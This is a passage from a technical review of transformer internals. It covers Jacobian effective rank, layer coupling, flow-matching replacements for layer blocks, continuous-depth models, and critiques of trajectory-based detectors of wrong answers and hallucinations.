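If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. In Llama, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive through all the layers.

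A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the response, but it doesn't limit how many features the model can carry forward. For example, if a matrix product has one singular value of 100 and a thousand of 1, the squared values add up to 11,000. The largest accounts for 91% of that total, and the effective rank is 2.5, even though disturbances in a thousand other directions keep their original size. Without the squaring, the same matrix would have an effective rank of 724. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same final state, so some information from the other directions has to remain.

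The effective rank of OLMo's full product was about 326 before training and 42 after it, a drop by a factor of about 8. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained value as two orders of magnitude lower, but they are comparing it with 4,006, the value for the last untrained layer alone. The factor of 8 is also uncertain, because they kept only 512 singular values for the full products. This limits the effective rank to 512, so the untrained value may be too low. The same limit applies to Llama's 436.

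Averaging probably also lowers the rank, since it cancels effects that differ between contexts, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a study by Golden that found a similar collapse in Llama 3.2 3B without averaging, with a "stable rank" of 1 to 3. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so it has the same weakness and would be 1.1 in the example above.

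### Removing the non-normal part

Why do a few directions dominate? After a suitable rotation of the axes, any matrix becomes upper triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and its non-normal part above it. This is the Schur decomposition,

$$J = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*,$$

where $Q$ holds the new axes, $\Lambda$ the eigenvalues and $N$ the non-normal part. The matrix $A$ already has this form. Its effective rank is almost exactly 1 as it stands, because one singular value is 400 times the other, but becomes 2 if we delete the 10.

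Fernando and Guitchounts did the same to every layer's average Jacobian and recomputed the full product. In separate tests, they doubled $N$, replaced it with random numbers of the same total size, or kept $\Lambda + N$ but chose the axes at random.

| Effective rank of the full product | Llama | OLMo, trained | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| Non-normal part removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
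| Non-normal part doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Non-normal part replaced by random numbers | 216 | 349 | |
| Random axes | 16.5 | 305 | |

The unchanged values differ slightly from the earlier 6.7 and 42, apparently because the two calculations multiply and truncate the matrices differently.

Replacing the trained non-normal part with a random one of the same size raises the rank, which shows that the trained part's particular arrangement lowers it. In Llama, the triangular shape produces most of this reduction whichever axes are used, whereas in OLMo the reduction also depends on the trained axes.

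Fernando and Guitchounts write that removing the non-normal part "largely dissolves" the bottleneck. That description fits OLMo, where the rank returns to about its untrained value of 326. In Llama, the rank is only 45, less than a tenth of the 512 that the calculation allows, so the eigenvalues and their axes must account for much of the collapse.

They also take the result to suggest that non-normality is central to what the model computes. The experiment can't show this, because they changed a chain of matrices and never ran the changed model on text. They also removed the non-normal part, which makes up 83% of the sum of squared entries in an early layer's Jacobian (a Henrici departure of 0.91), and removing that much of anything would have large effects.

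### Which coordinates the layers amplify

The same study links the Jacobians to patterns of correlation between individual coordinates. Fernando and Guitchounts connected each coordinate to the 20 others whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then used an algorithm to sort the network into communities. Some coordinates link to several communities. In trained OLMo, layers amplified disturbances to these boundary coordinates more than disturbances to coordinates inside a single community. The difference was statistically significant in none of the 32 layers before training, in 14 layers about a third of the way through training, and in 24 layers at the end.

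The effect appeared at 16 of Llama's 32 layers. In Gemma, it was positive at 4 of 42 layers and negative at 13, most of which were strongly non-normal. Across all the models, higher self-alignment was associated with stronger amplification of boundary coordinates.

The extent of the effect depends on the algorithm. With three alternative algorithms, the effect appeared at 13% to 38% of the trained OLMo's layers instead of 75%. It was also modest, with a median size of a quarter of a standard deviation. The communities themselves were present without training. At every layer of the untrained OLMo, they explained more of the Jacobian than random groupings did.

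### Do different layers stretch the same directions?

A disturbance grows fastest if each layer stretches the directions that the previous layer has just enlarged. Aubry and colleagues looked for a related pattern, which they call transformer block coupling. They computed the Jacobians $R_l$, without the identity, on complete prompts, so attention to other tokens was included. Then they took the leading singular directions of one layer, $U'$ for outputs and $V'$ for inputs, and used them to describe another layer's Jacobian:

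$$U'^\top R_l V'.$$

If the two layers read from the same directions and write to the same directions, this matrix is diagonal. It was nearly diagonal for many pairs of layers in trained models, but not in untrained ones. Coupling rose throughout the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B and was strongest between neighbouring layers.

Models with more coupling also did better on a leaderboard of six benchmarks, with an $R^2$ of 0.8. Coupling predicted the scores better than parameter count, depth or width did. The correlation doesn't show that coupling improves a model, since longer or better training could raise both. In small image models, Aubry and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.93 between coupling and accuracy, but the data points were successive stages of three training runs, and almost anything that increases during training would correlate with accuracy.

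The printed score has a further problem. It is

$$c = 1 - \frac{\lVert U'^\top R_l V' - S \rVert_F}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of the $K$ largest singular values $s_i$ of $R_l$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squares of the entries. If the two layers are unrelated, the product is close to zero. With equal singular values, the score is then about $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$. The benchmark comparison used a tenth of the model's width for $K$, or 409 in a model of width 4,096, which gives 0.95 for no coupling at all. When one singular value dominates, unrelated layers score close to 0 instead. Differences between models may therefore partly reflect how evenly their singular values are spread. Scoring each model again with randomly rotated singular vectors would give the missing baseline.

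Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling explains why hidden states grow exponentially with depth, but their argument also has to assume that the input and output directions coincide. For example, if every layer has $R = 0.1\,uv^\top$, where the unit vectors $v$ and $u$ are the directions it reads from and writes to, the layers are perfectly coupled whether or not $u = v$. If $u = v$, a disturbance $v$ grows by 10% per layer and is 21 times as large after 32 layers. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, no layer reads what the others have written, so the disturbance becomes $v + 3.2u$, which is only 3.4 times its original length.

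Llama 3.1 8B seems closer to the second case. Its steps have a self-alignment below 0.20, and Fernando and Guitchounts found no more overlap than chance would predict between the directions one layer writes to and those the next layer reads from. In trained OLMo, the overlap between neighbouring steps was 3.8 times the chance level, but only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Farid similarly found that training small Pythia models made each layer stretch disturbances more, but made the directions that consecutive layers stretch less aligned. The growth rate through the whole network settled within the first 3% of training, while the rates of individual layers kept rising. Aubry and colleagues, however, saw coupling between layers increase over training in larger models of the same family. Both results can be true if layers' input directions become more alike and their output directions become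 more alike, while the input directions remain different from the output directions. Measuring the overlap among input directions, among output directions, and between the two on the same Pythia checkpoints would show whether this happens.

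## Training a velocity field to replace layers

The velocity fields so far describe layers that remain in the model. We can also train a velocity field to carry hidden states from the input of a block of layers to its output, replace the block with that field, and test how well the model still works.

### Flow matching

The usual training method, flow matching, comes from image generation, where a network learns to turn random noise into pictures. Training a neural ODE in the original way means solving the differential equation again at every training step, which is slow. Lipman and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, and Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, avoid this by choosing the paths in advance and training the network to predict the velocity along them. With straight paths, the procedure for layers $m$ to $n$ of a transformer is:

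1. Run the original model on some text and record a token's state $x_0$ before layer $m$ and its state $x_1$ after layer $n$.
2. Pick a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 and compute the point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on the straight line between them.
3. Give the network $x_t$ and $t$, and train it to predict the displacement by minimising $\lVert u(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$.

To use the trained field $u$, we start at $x_0$ and take $k$ Euler steps of duration $1/k$. With a perfect field, one step would be enough, because the velocity is constant along each line. As in flow-based steering, $t$ is an artificial time, so $t = 0.5$ does not have to correspond to any layer inside the block.

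### The Latent Flow Transformer

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the 24-layer Pythia-410M in *Latent Flow Transformer*. Their velocity network is a transformer layer from the original model, plus a small MLP that rescales and shifts the layer's internal vectors according to $t$. The velocity is the layer's output minus its input. Because the layer includes attention, a token's velocity can depend on the other tokens, which a field for single tokens wouldn't allow.

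They replaced either 6 or 12 layers, starting at layer 6, and trained the new layer on 2.6 billion tokens. To measure the damage, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the original and modified models' probabilities for the next token $w$. It is zero if the two agree exactly. The original model's perplexity is 9.02.

| Change to the model | Divergence | Perplexity |
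|---|---|---|
| Skip 1 layer | 0.257 | 11.43 |
| Skip 2 layers | 0.529 | 15.27 |
| Skip 3 layers | 0.932 | 22.59 |
| Replace 6 layers: regression | 0.305 | 12.45 |
| Replace 6 layers: flow matching, 3 steps | 0.407 | 13.98 |
| Replace 6 layers: Flow Walking, 3 steps | 0.254 | 11.86 |
| Replace 12 layers: regression | 0.864 | 21.97 |
| Replace 12 layers: flow matching, 3 steps | 1.232 | 31.91 |
| Replace 12 layers: Flow Walking, 3 steps | 0.736 | 19.92 |

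Wu and colleagues emphasise that replacing six layers by flow matching does less damage than skipping two. (They give the 0.407 figure for twelve layers in their introduction, but for six in their results table.) Skipping layers is an easy baseline to beat, though, because it involves no training.

Regression is a better comparison. It trains a single transformer layer to map $x_0$ directly to $x_1$, with no time variable or path, and it beat flow matching on both blocks. This isn't very surprising, because a single Euler step uses only the velocity at $t = 0$, and predicting that velocity is exactly the regression layer's task. The flow network must also learn the velocities at all later times with the same weights. That would help if extra steps corrected earlier errors, but three steps were hardly better than one for the smaller block and slightly worse for the larger one.

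### Why crossing paths are a problem

Wu and colleagues suspect that flow matching struggles because many of the straight lines pass close to one another. A velocity field can't send two tokens in different directions from the same place at the same time.

Suppose one path runs from −1 to 1, with position $-1 + 2t$ and velocity 2, and another runs from 1 to −1, with position $1 - 2t$ and velocity −2. Both are at 0 when $t = 0.5$. As in the example of two contexts, the best fit there is the average of the two velocities, which is zero, so a point that arrives at 0 at that moment stops.

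A real network also can't switch abruptly from 2 to −2, so it slows points down before they reach the middle. A point that started on the left is therefore still slightly left of 0 just after $t = 0.5$. The only training path on that side is now the one heading for −1, so the field carries the point back to where it started. The same happens on the right. The final positions are correct, −1 and 1, but each point has ended up at the other's destination.

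Liu, Gong and Liu show that any exactly trained flow reproduces the distribution of points at every time but "rewires" the paths wherever they cross. This is harmless in image generation, where any noise may become any picture. In a language model, however, a token would continue with a state that belongs to another token. Liu, Gong and Liu straighten winding paths by training a second flow on the rewired pairs, but this does not help here because those pairs can match one token's starting state with another token's final state.

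Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) prove in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that no flow on a line can swap −1 and 1. When they trained a neural ODE to swap them, it sent both points to zero. But one residual layer with $f(x) = -2x$ can do it, since $x + f(x) = -x$. Discrete layers can make points jump past each other, so a stack of layers may compute a function that no flow in the same space can.

An extra dimension removes the obstacle. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) can swap places without meeting by moving half a turn around the origin. The paths must curve, because straight lines between the same endpoints would still cross at the origin. *Simulation-Free Training of Neural ODEs on Paired Data* (2024) instead keeps the paths straight and trains encoders to place the inputs and outputs where the paths don't cross.

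### Do the paths of hidden states cross?

In a space with 1,024 dimensions, exact crossings should be very rare. Let $a$ be the difference between two tokens' states before the block and $b$ the difference after it. At time $t$, the two straight lines are a distance

$$\lVert (1-t)a + t b \rVert$$

apart. This can reach zero only if $b$ points in exactly the opposite direction to $a$. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles and equally long, the lines never come closer than 71% of their initial distance. The residual stream also carries $a$ forward into $b$, which makes a complete reversal less likely.

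Wu and colleagues measure the problem with a "recoupling ratio". They take 256 tokens and match starting states to final states so that the total distance is as small as possible. The ratio is the share of tokens whose best match is not their own final state. If we use squared distances, a ratio of zero guarantees that no two lines in the sample cross. Any two tokens then satisfy

$$\lVert x_0 - x_1\rVert^2 + \lVert y_0 - y_1\rVert^2 \le \lVert x_0 - y_1\rVert^2 + \lVert y_0 - x_1\rVert^2,$$

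which simplifies to $a \cdot b \ge 0$, so $b$ can't be opposite to $a$.

The ratio was 0.53 between layers 0 and 6 and zero between layers 6 and 18. They conclude that the middle layers are the best candidates for replacement, which fits other evidence that the first layers behave differently. But their results table covers only blocks that start at layer 6, so it doesn't show whether the ratio can be used to choose the best block to replace.

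Flow matching did much worse than regression on the 12-layer block, even though the sample of 256 tokens had no crossings there. This is also evidence that crossings didn't cause the poor results. The sample could have missed near-crossings that matter among billions of tokens, but it's at least as plausible that one layer is too small to learn the velocities at every time in the flow.

### Flow Walking

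In training with their alternative, Flow Walking, the network takes three steps from $x_0$, at randomly chosen times, and the loss is the squared distance between its final state and $x_1$. The loss doesn't constrain the states in between, so paths can bend around each other. On toy data, training with only one or two steps failed to produce a usable field.

Flow Walking beat regression on both blocks when it used three steps at inference, but part of this advantage comes from extra computation. With a single step, its divergence was 0.300, almost the same as regression's 0.305. Each step uses a halfway estimate, so it evaluates the network twice. Three steps take six evaluations, as many as the smaller block has layers, while the regression layer runs once. For that block, the method therefore saves parameters but little or no computation.

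When the velocity field replaced the 6-layer block, the squared error in the states it produced was 0.7% of the target's squared length. Skipping a single layer gave an error of 18%, yet the output divergences were nearly identical in the two cases. As with linear replacements for MLPs, a small error in activation space doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model's predictions.

### Models built with continuous depth

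Instead of replacing layers afterwards, one can train a transformer whose weights are continuous functions of depth. Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, use a small network to generate every weight matrix from the time $t$:

$$W(t) = \mathrm{Proj}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Sinusoidal}(t))\big).$$

The sinusoidal part turns $t$ into a list of sines and cosines, and the projection turns the MLP's output into a matrix. On web text, this model had slightly lower perplexity than an ordinary transformer at all four sizes tested, for example 15.43 against 15.64 for a 36-layer GPT and 9.68 against 10.17 for a Llama with 1.2 billion parameters. Sharing the same weights across all layers was much worse, raising the smallest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.87 to 36.27.

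So a language model can work well with weights that vary smoothly, but the extra trainable parameters in this one may account for its small improvement. The projection makes each $W(t)$ a weighted sum of fixed, learned matrices. On web text, Tong and colleagues needed an MLP output of about 144 numbers for the best results, which means about 144 learned matrices for each type of weight, compared with 36 in a 36-layer GPT.

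They then found that the eigenvalues of the learned query-key and output-value matrices grew with depth and peaked near the last layers. Positive output-value eigenvalues dominated in some late heads, which means attraction if tokens are viewed as particles. They also used Lyapunov exponents to measure how strongly each earlier word affects the next one. In a text about the band BIGBANG, for instance, the band's name strongly affected the prediction of "its". The eigenvalues of ordinary transformers showed no clear pattern across layers, so the smooth growth may come from this model's architecture.

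Tong and colleagues also argue that growing weights prevent the clustering that particle theory predicts. They simulated 40 tokens in three dimensions under attention alone, with random weight matrices multiplied by a scale that could vary with depth $s$, which runs from 0 to 1. The tokens clustered when the scale was constant at 0.5, but not when it grew, for example as $0.5\,s^4$. The average of $0.5\,s^4$ is only 0.1, however, so attention was also five times weaker overall. A run with a constant scale of 0.1 would show whether the growth itself matters.

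### Testing for continuity with a different solver

If a model has learned a true continuous flow, computing the path more accurately should barely change the result. Jemley (2026) tested this in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* by replacing two middle layers of a six-layer model with a neural ODE, training it with four Euler steps, and then recomputing the paths with a high-precision solver. The results differed by 0.068%, which Jemley takes as proof of an intrinsic continuous field.

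The test is a good idea, but this model was almost certain to pass it. A learned factor $\alpha$, which was 0.065 after training, multiplies the velocity. The acceleration is therefore proportional to $\alpha^2$, and four Euler steps differ from the exact path by about an eighth of the acceleration. If the unscaled velocity is about as large as the state and changes at a similar rate, the expected error is $0.065^2/8$, or 0.053% of the state's length. The close agreement therefore mainly shows that the block moves the states very little.

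The high-precision solver takes smaller steps where the velocity changes quickly. Jemley steered the model towards completing "The movie was" with "good" or "bad", and found that the solver needed 14 evaluations of the field for positive steering and 20 for negative. He suggests that negative steering has to bend the path against the model's preference for "good". However, this solver uses six evaluations per step, so the difference is only one step.

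Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, treated each attention and MLP sublayer of Qwen3 as a velocity field acting for one unit of time, and applied a more accurate solver to it. Qwen3 takes one Euler step per sublayer, while their model takes two midpoint steps, which evaluate the sublayer four times in total. After 100,000 steps of further pretraining, followed by fine-tuning, their 0.6-billion-parameter version answered 17.8% of questions correctly across eight scientific tasks, compared with 10.1% for a fine-tuned Qwen3 of the same size.

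A fairer control used the same further training data and also evaluated each sublayer four times, but in a plain loop. It scored 12.0%, so the numerical scheme seems to help. This isn't evidence that Qwen3's layers were approximating a flow, because the weights changed during the further training. Fan and colleagues say they don't assume a unique underlying trajectory.

### The same endpoints by another path

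A successful replacement shows that a simpler map takes the block's inputs to nearly the same outputs. It doesn't show that the original layers followed the learned path, because training never used the states inside the block.

The two paths can be far apart. Suppose a block has six layers whose steps have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, which is close to what Aubry and colleagues measured in trained models. The block's input and output are then $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$ apart. After three layers, the real state is 1.22 away from the midpoint of the straight line, half the distance between input and output. A flow that follows the straight line could reproduce the block's output perfectly and still be off by 1.22 halfway through.

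Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, prove a related result for continuous-time transformers. If training only penalises errors in the final output, infinitely many velocity fields are optimal, and some produce very winding paths. Adding a penalty on the squared speed leaves exactly one optimal solution. The preference for short, direct paths therefore comes from the penalty, not the task.

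To learn about the original path, we have to compare intermediate states. Several recent studies do this for image models. In *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one block, applied repeatedly, to imitate a 28-layer image generator at several depths as well as at the output. This reduced the parameters from 675 million to 4.3 million. But they used the small model only to pick promising random noise for the original generator, which still made the final picture, so the small model's imitation may be rough.

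*Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar method that divides each error by the length of the original state, so that the long states of the last layers don't dominate. If a shared block like this accurately predicted the intermediate states of new inputs, that would be evidence that the original path follows a simple rule. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that two repeated blocks recover 96% of the accuracy of the image model DINOv2, measured by a linear probe on the final representation. The compression is impressive, but accuracy at the output is again only weak evidence that the intermediate states match.

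Training can also make a straight path an accurate description of how hidden representations move. *LiFT* (2026) trains an image generator that applies a shared core repeatedly, and gives each pass a target on a straight line. *One Model, Many Depths* (2026) adds a training penalty that makes the steps of successive layers point in a common direction, so that repeating the last computed step can replace a dropped layer.

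## Whether a path shows that an answer is wrong

A recorded path may be useful even if no smooth flow produced it. Several groups have trained classifiers to predict from the changes across layers whether an answer is right. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that these changes contain a general signature of valid reasoning which a classifier limited to one layer misses.

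### What steps can add to a single state

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a detector that receives $h_0$ and all the steps has at least as much information as one that receives only $h_{16}$. If it does better, that may be because it receives information from more layers. Each step is the difference between two consecutive states, so the steps contain no information that the full set of states lacks.

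Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's state almost always identifies the whole prompt, including any answer in it. Detecting a wrong answer therefore depends less on how much information the state holds than on how easily a small classifier can extract correctness from limited training data, and on whether the result carries over to new kinds of question.

Steps could help with that. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the step at layer $l$ by a weight vector $w_l$. Regrouping the terms gives

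$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w_l\cdot v_l = -w_0\cdot h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}(w_{l-1}-w_l)\cdot h_l + w_{L-1}\cdot h_L.$$

This is an ordinary linear classifier on the states, except that its weight vectors must add up to zero, so anything that stays the same at every layer has no effect on the output. If that constant part mostly reflects an answer's wording, ignoring it may stop the classifier from learning shortcuts that fail on other datasets. But ignoring it does harm if it contains information about correctness.

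A fair test therefore needs two classifiers, one given states and the other given steps, with the same design, size, tokens, layers and training data.

### A classifier for steps

Damirchi and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question with each of its candidate answers and ran every pair through a frozen model. They put the steps of all tokens at all layers into one sequence. An LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory, used this sequence to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The language model generated no text, so an "error" here is a wrong option from the dataset, not a mistake in the model's own reasoning.

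Before training the LSTM, the researchers tried fixed measures: speed, its first and second differences, two kinds of curvature, and path length. Speed worked best, and on some datasets choosing answers by speed was more accurate than choosing them by the model's own likelihoods. But no measure beat the likelihoods consistently in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results were even less consistent in Qwen2.5-14B. This counts against any general rule that paths are more curved or faster when the answer is wrong.

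The LSTM did better. It was trained on one of eight datasets at a time and tested on the others, plus a ninth. The baseline was a linear probe on the last token's state in the middle layer. In Llama, the LSTM's average accuracy on datasets it wasn't trained on was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than the probe's, whichever dataset was used for training. On new questions from the training dataset, the LSTM was more accurate than the probe in five of eight cases.

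One BoolQ result inflates the LSTM's lead over the probe. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ's yes/no questions, while the probe scored 55.5%. The LSTM scored only 85.1% on BoolQ when trained on BoolQ itself. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's lead after ARC-Challenge training falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Comparing the probe with the LSTM is also unfair, because the probe uses only one layer and one token and has far fewer parameters. Damirchi and colleagues do report a fair comparison for three training sets, using the same LSTM on states instead of steps.

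| Training set | Probe | LSTM on states | LSTM on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 |
| Average | 68.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 |

Switching from the probe to an LSTM on states raises average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 7.8 percentage points, and switching from states to steps adds only 0.8. So about nine tenths of the improvement comes from more layers, more tokens and a larger classifier. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the OpenBookQA result to the dataset's prompts, which include a supporting fact whose wording could mislead a classifier on states. This explanation is plausible but rests on one dataset.

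The pattern was similar for toxic language. On ToxiGen, a dataset that the classifiers hadn't trained on, classifiers using steps were more accurate than those using states in three of four models, by at most 2.2 points, and 1.2 points less accurate in the fourth. On the two benchmarks that resembled the training data, classifiers using states were more accurate in all four models. Using steps may therefore make a classifier slightly more robust but somewhat less accurate on familiar data.

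Depth seems to matter. Given only the last token's steps across all layers, the LSTM scored 73.7% after training on ARC-Challenge and 76.1% after training on ARC-Easy. Given all tokens but only one layer, it scored 70.4% and 70.8%, respectively.

Damirchi and colleagues also argue that the order of the steps matters, because a network that averaged over them did 3.6 to 6.1 points worse on unfamiliar datasets. But that network had no information about which layer or token each step came from. Labelling each step with its layer and token before averaging would show whether the order itself matters.

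### Adding location to motion

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, from the same institute, still applies the LSTM to steps but argues that steps alone don't determine the computation. The same step can mean different things in different places. For example, a path that goes from 0 to 3 in steps of 1 has the same steps as one that goes from 10 to 13.

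The steps leave out only the starting state, since adding them up recovers everything else. In Llama, that state depends only on the token, which the first layer's step probably identifies. The practical problem is that the LSTM has to learn to add up the steps.

The new detector has two small added parts that supply the location. Both take states from six layers between layers 8 and 28 and scale each state to unit length. The "direction" part compresses these states for the answer's tokens. The "region" part uses only the answer's last token and replaces its position with the nearest of 128 learned reference points.

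| Training set | Probe | Steps | Steps and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

These are again average accuracies on unfamiliar reasoning datasets, in Llama 3.1 8B. Location adds 7 to 12 points, and parameter count doesn't explain the gain. An LSTM with 25.7 million parameters, run on steps, still scored about 10 points below the full detector, which has 5.1 million.

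The same experiments weaken the original case for steps. In these experiments, the probe used the layer that did best on validation data instead of always using the middle one. After training on the same dataset, the methods rank in opposite orders on ARC-Challenge in the two papers.

| Model | Paper | Probe | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Damirchi and colleagues | 75.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Reasoning Errors* | 69.0 | 62.2 |
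| Qwen2.5-14B | Damirchi and colleagues | 75.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | *Reasoning Errors* | 82.8 | 75.7 |

Differences in scoring or data preparation might change both columns, but they don't obviously explain a reversal. Averaged over three training sets and eight test sets, steps scored 2.7 points higher than the probe in Llama, matched it in Qwen2.5-14B and scored 2.5 points lower in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

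Every ablation starts from the steps and adds location, so the most important comparison, a detector that uses location alone, is missing. The closest substitute is a variant that trains the parts together and then scores each one separately. On ARC-Challenge, the direction part alone got 73.2%, the steps 59.4% and the combination 75.1%, so a detector that ignores motion might do nearly as well on reasoning questions. The direction part has about 38,000 parameters, compared with 4.7 million for the LSTM. On FACTOR-expert, where the wrong options change a single fact, direction alone scored 69.5% and the combination only 57.2%. Steps did have the best single score on VitaminC, a set of claims to check against evidence.

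If an answer counted as correct whenever any of the three parts was right, the score would be 3 to 21 points higher than the trained combination's. This is weak evidence that the parts complement each other, because three independent guessers that are each right 60% of the time would score 94% under the same rule.

The claim that steps suppress wording is also less certain than it looks. A regression could predict 8.6% of the variation in an answer's wording from the raw state that the probe receives, but only 0.7% from the LSTM's summary of the steps. The raw state is a classifier's input and has 4,096 numbers, while the summary comes from inside a trained classifier and has 256. Training, rather than the subtraction of neighbouring states, may therefore have removed the information about wording. Running the same regression on the raw steps would settle this.

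Answer length needs a further check. The study excludes two datasets on which picking the shortest answer works well, and treats the others as safe because this rule scores below chance on them. On OpenBookQA, the rule scores 3.8%, where chance is 25%. The score may be low because ties count as failures, but it could also be low because right answers tend to be long, which a classifier could exploit just as easily.

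On some factual questions, choosing the answer to which Llama assigns the highest probability works better than using the detector. This method scored 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6% on the three FACTOR datasets, while the full detector scored 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5%. On reasoning, the detector scored 18 points higher.

### How strong is a single layer?

Related work on hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) also suggests that the baseline needs care. These studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. *ICR Probe* (2025), an early detector in this line of work, measures how much attention and the MLP contribute to each layer's update and combines the results across all layers.

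Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models on three datasets with paired true and false answers. A regularised linear probe on the best layer scored 0.952, and averaging probes from five layers raised this to 0.954. When they removed the single direction between the average true and average false states, detection fell to 0.499. They limit their conclusions to paired data. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger benefit from using more layers, with gains of 1.8 to 4.8 points over the best single layer.

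Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, come closer to isolating the effect of the steps between layers. Their detector uses the differences between the states of four upper layers. On HaluBench, it scored 0.911, and a linear probe on one layer scored 0.915. On RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods they tested did significantly better than chance. They also tried concatenating the states without subtracting them, and conclude that the detector's success comes mainly from the choice of upper layers. This control isn't quite exact, because it used three layers instead of four.

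They found a more basic problem in four of their six datasets, where the prompt included both the right and the wrong answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity of the two answers' wording reached 0.98. A high score on such data is therefore not evidence that a detector has found anything in the model's computation.

The path from one reasoning step to the next may also show whether an answer is correct. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) predicted whether the final answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.83 from late steps and 0.63 from early ones. These results provide little evidence about motion across layers.

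### Aligning coordinates between layers

A third approach tracks the competition between possible next tokens. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) look only at directions that affect this competition. Those directions change with depth, which makes movement between layers hard to measure. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) warn in *SemRF* that apparent motion may be measurement drift unless the coordinates stay comparable from layer to layer.

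Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the normalised state at each layer and subtract the fixed shift that some normalisation layers add. RMSNorm has no such shift, so this changes nothing in models such as Llama 3 and Mistral.
2. Within a window of eight layers, find the top-ranked next token and its 32 closest competitors. Subtract each competitor's row of the unembedding matrix from the top token's row, and keep the 16 main directions of these differences as the columns of a matrix $U$.
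3. Describe each state by its 16 coordinates, $p = U^\top h$.
4. When the next window brings a new matrix $U'$, compute the singular value decomposition $U'^\top U = P\Sigma Q^\top$ and convert the old coordinates with $R = PQ^\top$. The aligned step is $p' - Rp$.

$R$ is the rotation or reflection that aligns the two sets of axes as closely as possible. For example, suppose one window uses the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and the next uses the same two in reverse order. A state that stays at (3, 0, 0) has coordinates (3, 0) in the first window and (0, 3) in the second, so it appears to move a distance of 4.2. $R$ swaps the coordinates back, which removes the apparent movement.

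But $R$ can't correct for windows that cover different subspaces. If the first window uses the first and second axes and the second window uses the first and third, a motionless state at (0, 3, 0) has coordinates (0, 3) in the first window and (0, 0) in the second, so it still seems to move by 3. Jeong and colleagues record the change of subspace as a separate feature, but it can also distort the step lengths.

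A small recurrent network combines eight numbers per token and layer, including the aligned step length and the turning angle. It was trained to detect hallucinations in answers that five models had generated for HaluEval prompts, using labels from ChatGPT. AUROC was 0.62 to 0.76 on question answering, 0.65 to 0.70 on general prompts, 0.58 to 0.63 on summaries and 0.52 to 0.58 on dialogue. Without a reported result for a single-layer probe on the same answers, we can't tell whether using the path across layers improved detection.

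The detector is weak at flagging hallucinations. It flagged 63.2% of Phi-3's answers to questions, and 14.8% of the flagged answers were hallucinations, compared with 13.0% of all Phi-3's answers. It did best with Qwen2.5, where 38.8% of flagged answers were hallucinations, compared with 15.5% of all answers.

The flagged answers typically have a burst, a sudden large step in a narrow range of layers. Jeong and colleagues found that correct answers flagged by mistake had much the same burst, while hallucinations the detector missed looked like ordinary correct answers. The burst therefore explains why the detector flags an answer better than why the answer is wrong.

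### Changing the path

A classifier can use anything that correlates with errors, whether or not it causes them. To test whether the path causes errors, we have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Damirchi and colleagues leave this test to future work, and the detector with added location doesn't alter the model either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, but the steering it tested did not correct them.

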